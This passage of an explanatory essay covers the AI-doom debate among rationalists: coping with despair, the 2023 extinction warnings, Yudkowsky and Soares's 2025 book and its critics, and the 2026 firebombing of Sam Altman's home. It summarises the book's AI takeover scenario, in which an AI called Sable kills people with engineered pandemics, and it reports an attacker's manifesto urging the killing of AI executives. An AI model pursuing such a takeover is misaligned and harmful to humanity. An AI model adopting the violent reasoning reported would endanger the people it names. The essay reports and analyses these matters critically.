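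The third method is to decide to stay sane. He believes that part of the mind holds something like a prediction of what a person is about to do, which then becomes an instruction. He can get out of bed by picturing himself getting up and letting the picture turn into movement. He likewise refuses to picture himself falling apart, because someone who thinks a breakdown is the natural response to bad news may be rehearsing one. By "Sanity is a skill issue", his summary of this idea, he meant that people might be able to solve the problem, not that they should feel ashamed of it. He added that medication would probably work better when the cause is a shortage of some brain chemical.

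The post was popular, scoring 491 points according to LessWrong (2025). The member who had asked Yudkowsky to write it said similar remarks had helped them notice they could choose to be less melodramatic. But other readers pointed out that he had mostly explained what not to do. One asked what a person should do if their life had seemed meaningful because the world would outlast them. The reply was "Stay still, die quietly", on the grounds that this was at least better than going mad and that anyone could replace it with a better plan. Another reader objected that a sane person has to keep learning from others, and that Yudkowsky's contempt for journalists might lose him a real chance to influence the public. The researcher who had lost sleep over *The Precipice* said that anxiety was not drama, and that nothing in the post would have helped.

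That last objection limits the post's usefulness. Expectations probably do influence how people act out despair, but people mostly don't choose to have insomnia or panic. Yudkowsky's own stability isn't good evidence for his methods either, because, as he says, he may just not have other people's problems.

### Valentine's "exit"

Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, co-founded CFAR, was one of its senior instructors, and left in 2018. He writes in his forum profile that he realized in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In November 2022, as talk of doom intensified, he published "Here's the exit" for others who wanted to stop.

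His argument runs roughly as follows. A person carries some pain that they find unbearable, usually older than their interest in AI. Thinking hard about a catastrophe distracts them from it and seems to explain it. Their body responds to the imagined danger as it would to an attacker, and the racing heart and quick breathing make the danger feel more real. But the thinking doesn't relieve the original pain, so when it returns they think harder, much as an alcoholic reaches for another drink. Frightened people also frighten one another, and the most alarming ideas hold their attention best. Valentine remembered how thrilling this could be, when even the way CFAR dealt with the garbage at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive.

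Valentine proposed a test. If someone's body is preparing for an emergency, but their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes, they are not seeing their situation accurately. His remedy was to notice when thoughts of AI came up, pause for a few seconds to feel what was happening in the body, and then carry on with the day. He did not deny that AI was dangerous, but he claimed that people in this state could not see the danger clearly and would make it worse by trying to help.

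The post received 115 points and 180 comments on LessWrong (2022), which suggests that it provoked more argument than agreement. A few readers were deeply grateful. One, who had suffered serious distress over ideas they met on the forum, did not blame rationalist culture but thought the ideas could tip a person already in agony into psychosis.

Two others said they felt nothing like what Valentine described but still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One of them didn't like stories about saving the world, and would much rather have been building something new.

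Another objection challenged the test itself with the case of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days behind a door with a five-digit lock. Trying every combination at one per second would take nearly 28 hours, so the prisoner's survival depends on acting, though not within minutes. A defender of Valentine replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help the prisoner try the numbers. This seems right, but it narrows the claim to saying that fear lasting for months is a poor tool for solving a slow problem, which is true whether or not the fearful person is deluded.

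Critics also complained that Valentine had made his theory impossible to refute. He wrote that the wish for an answer about "the real AI problem" came from the addiction, so he could treat disagreement as a symptom. One member pointed out that the same argument would work against a fan of the Boston Red Sox. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo agreed that deep fear often leads to bad decisions, but rejected the idea that people are either drunk or sober. He wrote that most good work in history had probably come from people who were still dealing with their emotions. Valentine softened his position only a little. He didn't think people had to heal all their traumas before working on AI risk, but he saw basically no point in anyone working on it until they had dealt with this one.

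One reader suggested giving the same research problem to a frightened group and a calm group to see which made more progress. That would test the claim about bad work. To test the claim about where the fear comes from, researchers would have to find out whether people who recover from an old trauma also lower their estimates of the risk. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is evidence against the theory as a general explanation of the belief. People who had hardly thought about the subject, and so can't all have been addicted to it, gave the same median probability of disaster as everyone else. The theory is much more convincing as an account of some members' suffering, including his own.

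### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

In mid-2025 Valentine tried a gentler approach. *Consider chilling out in 2028* asks members to reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level. He chose the date because by then everyone could check *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

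He suspected that the talk of doom was like a Shepard tone, an audio illusion that seems to keep rising without ever getting higher. He tentatively suggested that many very intelligent people had suffered in infancy, before they had words for it, and could express their distress only by describing a terrifying world. He thought that when others agreed the world was terrifying, these people felt heard but not comforted, so they described it in still darker terms. He conceded that this explanation would be hard to disprove.

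His practical argument doesn't depend on the theory about infants. He argued that alarm helps people in a burning house because they can run, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, alarm exhausts them and the house keeps sinking. He thought the community had been trying to scare people into action for about twenty years, with doubtful results. He suspected that CFAR's main effect had been to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. He wanted members to describe a future they would like, because he heard them discuss only one to avoid.

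Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong year. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would contradict few of their predictions. Kokotajlo denied having exaggerated to frighten people. He said he had believed the dates when he wrote the scenario, and that his median had since moved about a year later, to the end of 2028, which he found a relief. This is also evidence against the Shepard tone comparison, because a person who needed the danger to keep growing would be unlikely to announce that it had receded. Another member first estimated in the mid-2000s that superintelligence would arrive between 2035 and 2045. Two decades later they expected it in about 2035, so their date had not kept moving later.

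Valentine then asked what members would expect to see by 2028 if emotional distress were driving the talk of doom. He got no good answer. One person pointed out that a delay shows only that superintelligence is further away, not that it will be safe. The obvious test would be to build it and see whether anyone survives, which this person compared to checking whether a gun is loaded by pulling the trigger. The same person said some developments would be reassuring, such as AI needing even more computing power than expected, or progress slowing even though AI was writing much of the code.

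AI has advanced so far since mid-2025 that January 2028 is unlikely to feel the same. But Valentine also wanted a review if the warnings had become more dire without a disaster following, which could still happen. One commenter replied that if burnout is the problem, people should relax now and work harder when the end looks near. Valentine agreed, and said he hadn't thought relaxing now was a real option.

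### Pensions, study and children

Valentine reported hearing members say they needn't save for retirement because they wouldn't live that long, and ask whether it was ethical to have children who might not grow up. Whether such reasoning holds depends on how likely catastrophe is. Suppose a dollar saved today will be worth three at retirement. For someone who gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe before then, the expected value of that dollar is $2.40, so they should probably keep saving. At 90 percent, it falls to 30 cents. Alexander and Yudkowsky could therefore reasonably make different decisions about a pension, although both are very worried about AI.

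A member called Justis made a similar argument about children. If the risk from AI is around 2 percent, it is comparable to the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash (about 1 percent) and much smaller than the risk of dying of cancer (about 14 percent). Parents accept those risks and take precautions such as wearing seatbelts. Scammell and DivineMango noted that the argument works only for people whose estimate of near-term doom is fairly low, perhaps below 40 percent. Cancer also usually comes late in life, so a parent may reasonably care more about a danger that could kill a child at age eight.

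Members' accounts of their own lives vary widely. One reader of the 2022 post, who had been donating to save lives, calculated that each year of life they paid for was worth only about 40 percent of what they had thought, because the people they saved would probably die soon anyway. The reader considered leaving a well-paid job to work on preventing a catastrophe, or going into art if there turned out to be no hope at all. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) compares the situation to a terminal diagnosis. Its writer had believed that science might soon defeat aging, and had spoken at their wedding in 2015 of a world where lovers never need to die. They were mourning the loss of thousands of years of life rather than a few decades, which may be one reason the forecast distresses some rationalists more than other people.

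Another member, Tsvi, had often seen people give up subjects that fascinated them for work that seemed more relevant to alignment, and begged them not to throw their minds away. Others changed very little. One, who works 50 to 70 hours a week, had been working as hard as they could since 2015 and thought they would do much the same if AI were five years closer or 15 years further off.

These posts show that the forecast has influenced some people's plans, but not how many. A member who keeps paying into a pension has no reason to write about it. People who already disliked their jobs or didn't want children may also find AI an acceptable reason to give for their choices. And a post usually records what someone intends at a painful moment, not what they did afterward. A 2026 survey of people who work on large risks is a better guide to how common the distress is.

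At the Bay Area's winter solstice gathering in December 2022, Clara Collier read from an essay C. S. Lewis wrote about the atomic bomb. Lewis told his readers that they had all been sentenced to death before anyone invented the bomb, and that if it came, they should be working, listening to music, bathing the children or playing darts with friends.

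## The extinction warnings of 2023 and 2025 and their critics

In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote on an internet forum that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI. A year later he made the same case in *Time* magazine. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and people who had never thought about AI could see how capable it was becoming. Three public warnings appeared within ten weeks in the spring of 2023.

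### The pause letter and the article in Time

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to step in if the laboratories refused. It listed familiar worries, such as propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, alongside the possibility that machines might one day replace humanity. Eventually 31,810 people signed, but the laboratories did not pause. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the first 1,100 signatories, along with the heads of two smaller AI companies. Some readers suspected that firms trailing in the AI race wanted the leaders to wait for them.

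Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which Time published on March 29, he called it an improvement but thought it asked for too little. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods became more efficient. Governments would track every specialized chip sold. He thought that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

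Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is close to what Yudkowsky wrote, but the headline omits his premise that everyone will die without the ban. On the Effective Altruism Forum, even people who shared his worry disagreed about that premise. One wrote that his plan makes sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99 percent but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20 percent. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. When critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, he answered that a state enforcing a treaty uses lawful force, which differs from violence by individuals.

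Members also argued about whether the article would help, and some feared it would alienate potential sympathizers. One member showed it to four thoughtful friends outside the movement. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone but thought the experts' concern justified slowing down, and another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. The article came up at a White House press briefing. A LessWrong commenter later called it a milestone in MIRI's turn from technical research to policy. Yudkowsky replied that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but that there was "just nothing else left."

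### The Statement on AI Risk

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a one-sentence warning so that more people could agree to it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released one on May 30. According to the statement, reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories who worked in AI. Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Meta scientist Yann LeCun, who had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honor,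 with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either.

The sentence could attract so many people because it left out how likely extinction was, how soon it might come and what anyone should do about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI could sign it and go on building AI, and someone who wanted to close his company could sign it too. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same wording.

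The Center for AI Safety said its *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took these dangers seriously. It largely succeeded, and critics could no longer describe the fear as peculiar to rationalists. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the statement very carefully, and that November the government held an international summit on AI safety.

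### The 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, came out on September 16, 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller lists. They argue that if companies build AI that is smarter than people at everything, it will end life on Earth. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which reduces the human population with engineered pandemics. They want every country to stop developing large general-purpose systems, possibly exempting narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

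In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual, while *The New Yorker* listed it among the best of the year. Some of the complaints came from people close to the cause. Collier, who had read from C. S. Lewis at the 2022 solstice, wrote in *More Was Possible* that it was more accessible than the pair's earlier writings but "significantly less coherent". The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* thought it should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read.

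In his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described the book as part of a long-running dispute about tactics. Incrementalists think moderation keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might rise up against AI if someone put the case bluntly. Alexander noticed that each side believes its honest opinion is also the best publicity, though neither has much evidence for this.

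In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a review for the *New Statesman*, Watkins (2025) dismissed the book as "not a serious book". He thought that Yudkowsky's real subject was death, and quoted the angry eulogy Yudkowsky wrote after his brother died at 19. Watkins may be right about Yudkowsky's motive, but he didn't assess the claim that AI would kill everyone, and admitted that he couldn't tell whether it was true. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had proposed nuclear strikes on data centers, but the *Time* article had proposed airstrikes.

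*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *The Argument*, held that the only thing that matters about such a book is whether it is correct. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, judged the case unproven. Shariatmadari (2025), in *The Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right and that everyone has an incentive to disbelieve this message. Yudkowsky's record is a reason not to take his word for it, though it matters less for the parts of the argument that other people can check.

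### Distraction from present harms

Many people who study the harms AI already causes thought the warnings drew attention away from those harms. Researchers had documented face-analysis software with higher error rates for some groups and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The House of Lords later took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

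Some of the people who gave the warnings made the complaint easy to believe. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once humanity was extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, instead wanted governments to deal with both kinds of danger.

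Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the complaint as an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms of today's AI.

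They found little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains this better than fear does. In 2024 California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They also doubted the second premise, because concern about one danger can lead people to think about others. They conceded some trade-offs may exist, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

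One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral. They show that interest in present harms held steady or grew, but they don't rule out that it would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### The headline experiments

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, at least for individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

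One group in each experiment read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included every rating.

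The headlines about extinction raised concern about it, with ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction rising by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction hypothesis predicts that concern about immediate harms will fall at the same time. The table shows how ratings of immediate harms differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

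| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

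Only one of the seven differences is in the direction the critics would expect. It falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about what worries the critics most. Participants rated the dangers after reading a few headlines once, whereas the public has heard these warnings for years, and by 2024 the control group had probably heard them too. A participant can also rate every danger highly, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page, and a regulator who hires someone to study engineered viruses can't spend the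 same salary on biased lending. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Safety and ethics researchers

Conference papers offer some evidence of what experts focus on. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but ethics papers remained between 5 and 7 percent of the total as the field grew rapidly.

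The counts can't show whether ethics would have grown faster if safety hadn't drawn attention from it, but they do show that the two fields focus on different things. About 78 percent of the ethics abstracts mentioned a harm to people or social groups, compared with 11 percent of the safety abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race. This partly reflects the definitions, which normally placed work on social bias under ethics. More surprisingly, only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with biological weapons, other dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI systems or ways of controlling them. Most safety researchers were studying how models work inside, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave better. Much of this work is useful whether or not one expects extinction.

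AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from the two fields and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, so the fields could grow much further apart if a few people left.

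However, they sorted papers by counting keywords, and by this method about half of the researchers with two or more papers had worked on both subjects, so the headline figure may overstate the division. Researchers in any specialty also tend to work with colleagues who share their interests, and it is hard to know how unusual this division is without figures for other pairs of fields. Roytburg and Miller think the two fields need each other, since both study how to see inside opaque systems and how people can supervise them.

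### Advertising and favorable rules

On the day the one-sentence statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy. The reasoning is that investors like powerful products, and a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the best-known critics of the warnings, objected to hearing them from "the same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Critics also charge that the companies want to write their own rules. *Nature*'s editors thought that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion of regulation and encouraged countries to race one another.

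Swoboda and colleagues reply that warning of extinction would be a strange way to sell a product. Tobacco and energy companies spent decades playing down the dangers of their products, because frightened voters ask for regulation. Swoboda and colleagues also cite whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep its staff from warning regulators, which a company trying to advertise its own dangers would have no reason to do. Many signatories were academics with nothing to sell, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in autumn 2026, also insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt.

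The charge is weakest against Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI years before OpenAI existed and wants governments to shut down the largest AI computers. But even a sincere warning can advertise the technology. The reviewer in Transformer wrote that Yudkowsky's talk of AI's potential power had proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". According to Watkins, Altman has suggested that Yudkowsky deserves the Nobel Peace Prize. Some people may have heard the warning that AI could become the most powerful technology in history and decided to build it first.

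The accusation about rules is harder to judge from what anyone said in 2023, because an executive who asks for regulation may expect it to burden smaller rivals more, or may simply be worried. Better evidence would be which bills each company supported or opposed, and who gained from the result.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more sweeping criticism in 2024. They traced much of the AI safety movement to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

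- transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human biological limits
- Extropianism, an optimistic branch of transhumanism from the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the expectation of smarter-than-human minds
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading through space and merging with machines
- Rationalism, meaning the LessWrong community
- effective altruism
- longtermism

In Silva's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that the movement inherited from early eugenics the habit of ranking people by intelligence. On this view, the ideal mind is a perfectly rational machine, which the movement's followers imagine bringing about either a paradise or an apocalypse. Gebru and Torres compare this to Christianity, as others did with Roko's basilisk. Because followers judge outcomes by their effect on humanity as a whole, they don't count even severe harm to one group, such as Black people,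 as a catastrophe.

Some of this history is accurate. Yudkowsky began as a singularitarian who wanted superintelligence as fast as possible. Interest in IQ is also easy to find on LessWrong. In the site's discussion of the *Time* article, two commenters argued about whether humanity was becoming genetically less intelligent and whether parents would soon select embryos for IQ.

But like the comparison with religion, this history does not show where the argument about AI goes wrong. The label also covers people who want opposite things. The commenter most worried about declining intelligence in that discussion was arguing against Yudkowsky and for building AI. Gebru and Torres can reply that hope and fear about superintelligence come from the same picture of it. They may be right, but the label still doesn't distinguish people who would ban the technology from people who would speed it up.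 The criticism is most useful when it is about whose suffering people notice, and it applies to Tegmark's reply about surveillance whether or not he is right about extinction.

### The accelerationists' objection

The same commenter claimed to speak for many in "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a loose online movement that wants AI sooner. He put the risk of ruin at about 1 percent and thought fear of AI could do enormous harm. As a precedent, he cited nuclear power, because he believed public fear had stifled its peaceful uses after the 1950s. He expected AI to speed up research on aging, so he thought restrictions might lead to hundreds of millions or even billions of deaths. Another participant warned that a 30-year ban could amount to "mass manslaughter".

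The strength of this objection depends on the risk of extinction. About 150,000 people die every day, or some 1.6 billion over 30 years. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths from its first day, and that a 30-year pause would remove all danger of extinction. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the pause would save more lives than would be lost to the delay if the risk of extinction without it were above about 20 percent. Scott Alexander's estimate is 20 percent.

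Changing the assumptions changes the threshold a lot. If superintelligence cured aging slowly or not at all, or if future generations count, a much smaller risk would justify waiting. If a pause removed only half of the danger, the risk would have to be 40 percent to justify it. On this last point, accelerationists make a serious argument that engineers learn from the failures of real systems, so 30 years without advanced AI might teach them almost nothing about making it safe. One member answered that the time would also allow governments to develop rules and inspections and spread them worldwide, but he admitted that he knew of no good example of people getting such things right without failing first.

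The headline experiments suggest that a brief warning has a modest effect on panic in the average reader, though a whole evening of argument might have a larger one.

### An audience at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, people could answer the same anonymous questions on their phones. The two men reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

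About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. The averages are approximate because people chose from seven ranges, so a move from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counted as 20 points.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The experts had probably heard Soares's arguments already, though ten people are too few to show much.

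This audience was not representative of the general public. They had come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and most of the publicity had gone to Harvard staff and students and a bookstore's mailing list. Even before Soares spoke, their average estimate was about three times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. About 93 percent already agreed with the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll. They were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

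The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously, and an hour spent thinking about any danger might make it seem more likely. Kestin and Soares could have accounted for these effects by randomly assigning some volunteers to hear a critic of the book, or a talk on another subject, and comparing the changes. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the 89 who remained would look more persuadable than the whole audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed people only on the night, so they couldn't tell whether the rise had faded by the following week.

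## The attack on Sam Altman's home, April 2026

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. Soon afterward, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where security staff said he had threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges.

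Two days later, police arrested two other people after someone fired a gun near the house. Some news reports treated the shooting as a second attack, but OpenAI said it had nothing to do with Altman.

### The charges and the defense

According to the federal *Criminal Complaint* (2026) by the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos, police found Moreno-Gama carrying a three-part document he had apparently written. In the first part he stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who seemed to be AI executives, board members and investors. If he was going to urge others to kill, he wrote, "I must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

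Federal prosecutors say the suspect traveled from Texas to kill Altman. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says they will treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. He faces 5 to 20 years in prison for attempting to destroy property with explosives, and up to 10 for possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that covers firebombs in federal law. California has brought eight more charges. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that they include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard.

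The defense and prosecution disagree about the defendant's state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, described a young man with a history of autism and mental illness who was in an acute crisis, and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that there was no evidence of mental health problems. She said she saw someone who understood what he believed his mission to be and pursued it diligently, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. But people with delusions can plan carefully, so evidence of planning doesn't rule out mental illness.

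ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a hearing on July 8. The court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial. Ward said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, but that the defense was not seeking diversion for the moment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether the evidence justified a trial. The federal case was also pending.

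It is not certain that he acted alone. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

### His links to activist groups

Moreno-Gama had spent time in online groups that discuss the dangers of AI. The best known is PauseAI, a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023. It took its name from that year's pause letter, and its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute.

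PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives the group's account of its connection to the suspect. He joined its public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and gave him a warning. He held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. The group banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

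In one message, from December 2025, he wrote "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026), a moderator responded that calls for violence would lead to a ban. Between January and March he published six long essays on his blog. In one, he compared building advanced AI to inviting conquest by a more advanced civilization, and praised the "warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas. KRDO reported that in an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

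He also joined the public forum of Stop AI, a smaller group whose founders had left PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in protest. By Stop AI's account, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner disappeared in November 2025 after allegedly assaulting a colleague during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI has since said that it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

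Nobody has documented a tie between Moreno-Gama and LessWrong. The FBI's affidavit does not mention the forum or any activist group. Press accounts say he read Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky is a bestselling author, and reading him does not make someone a member of the rationalist community. The Zizians, by contrast, had lived among rationalists for years.

### Altman's response

Altman posted a photograph of his husband and their young child, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. In a blog post, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as quoted in Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026). He thought society was going through perhaps its largest change ever, and that no small group of companies should decide how it turned out. He said much of the criticism of his industry came from sincere concern, and asked everyone to tone down their language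 and tactics.

Altman also said someone had warned him that a recent critical profile in *The New Yorker*, which he called "incendiary", was making things more dangerous for him. He now thought he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He later said he regretted the word "incendiary". No published evidence connects the profile to the attack, and Moreno-Gama had been writing about human extinction for months before the profile appeared.

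### Yudkowsky's argument against violence

PauseAI, Stop AI and leading rationalists condemned the attack. Yudkowsky's longest response was an essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which expanded his 2022 case against desperate acts. He argued that unlawful violence can't stop AI, just as killing puppies doesn't cure a child's cancer, however desperate the parent is. If a chief executive died or resigned, the company would appoint another, and if the company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used. He concluded that a ban has to cover every country and that only governments can enforce one.

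He also distinguished a state's lawful force from violence by individuals. He argued that people in a well-run state can learn the rules and avoid the force that backs them, whereas nobody can predict what an angry stranger will do. He compared his position to that of people who expected a nuclear war after 1945. They worked for international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines, because such attacks would not have prevented a war.

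Commenters on the LessWrong essay were mostly sympathetic, but some saw gaps in its argument. One thought the essay's comparison with puppies was poor, since an attacker would believe that Altman was speeding up AI and that removing him would gain time. Another suggested that the attacker wanted to frighten others out of the business or to prove his sincerity. The document's line about leading by example fits the second motive. A third asked what people should do if governments refuse to act.

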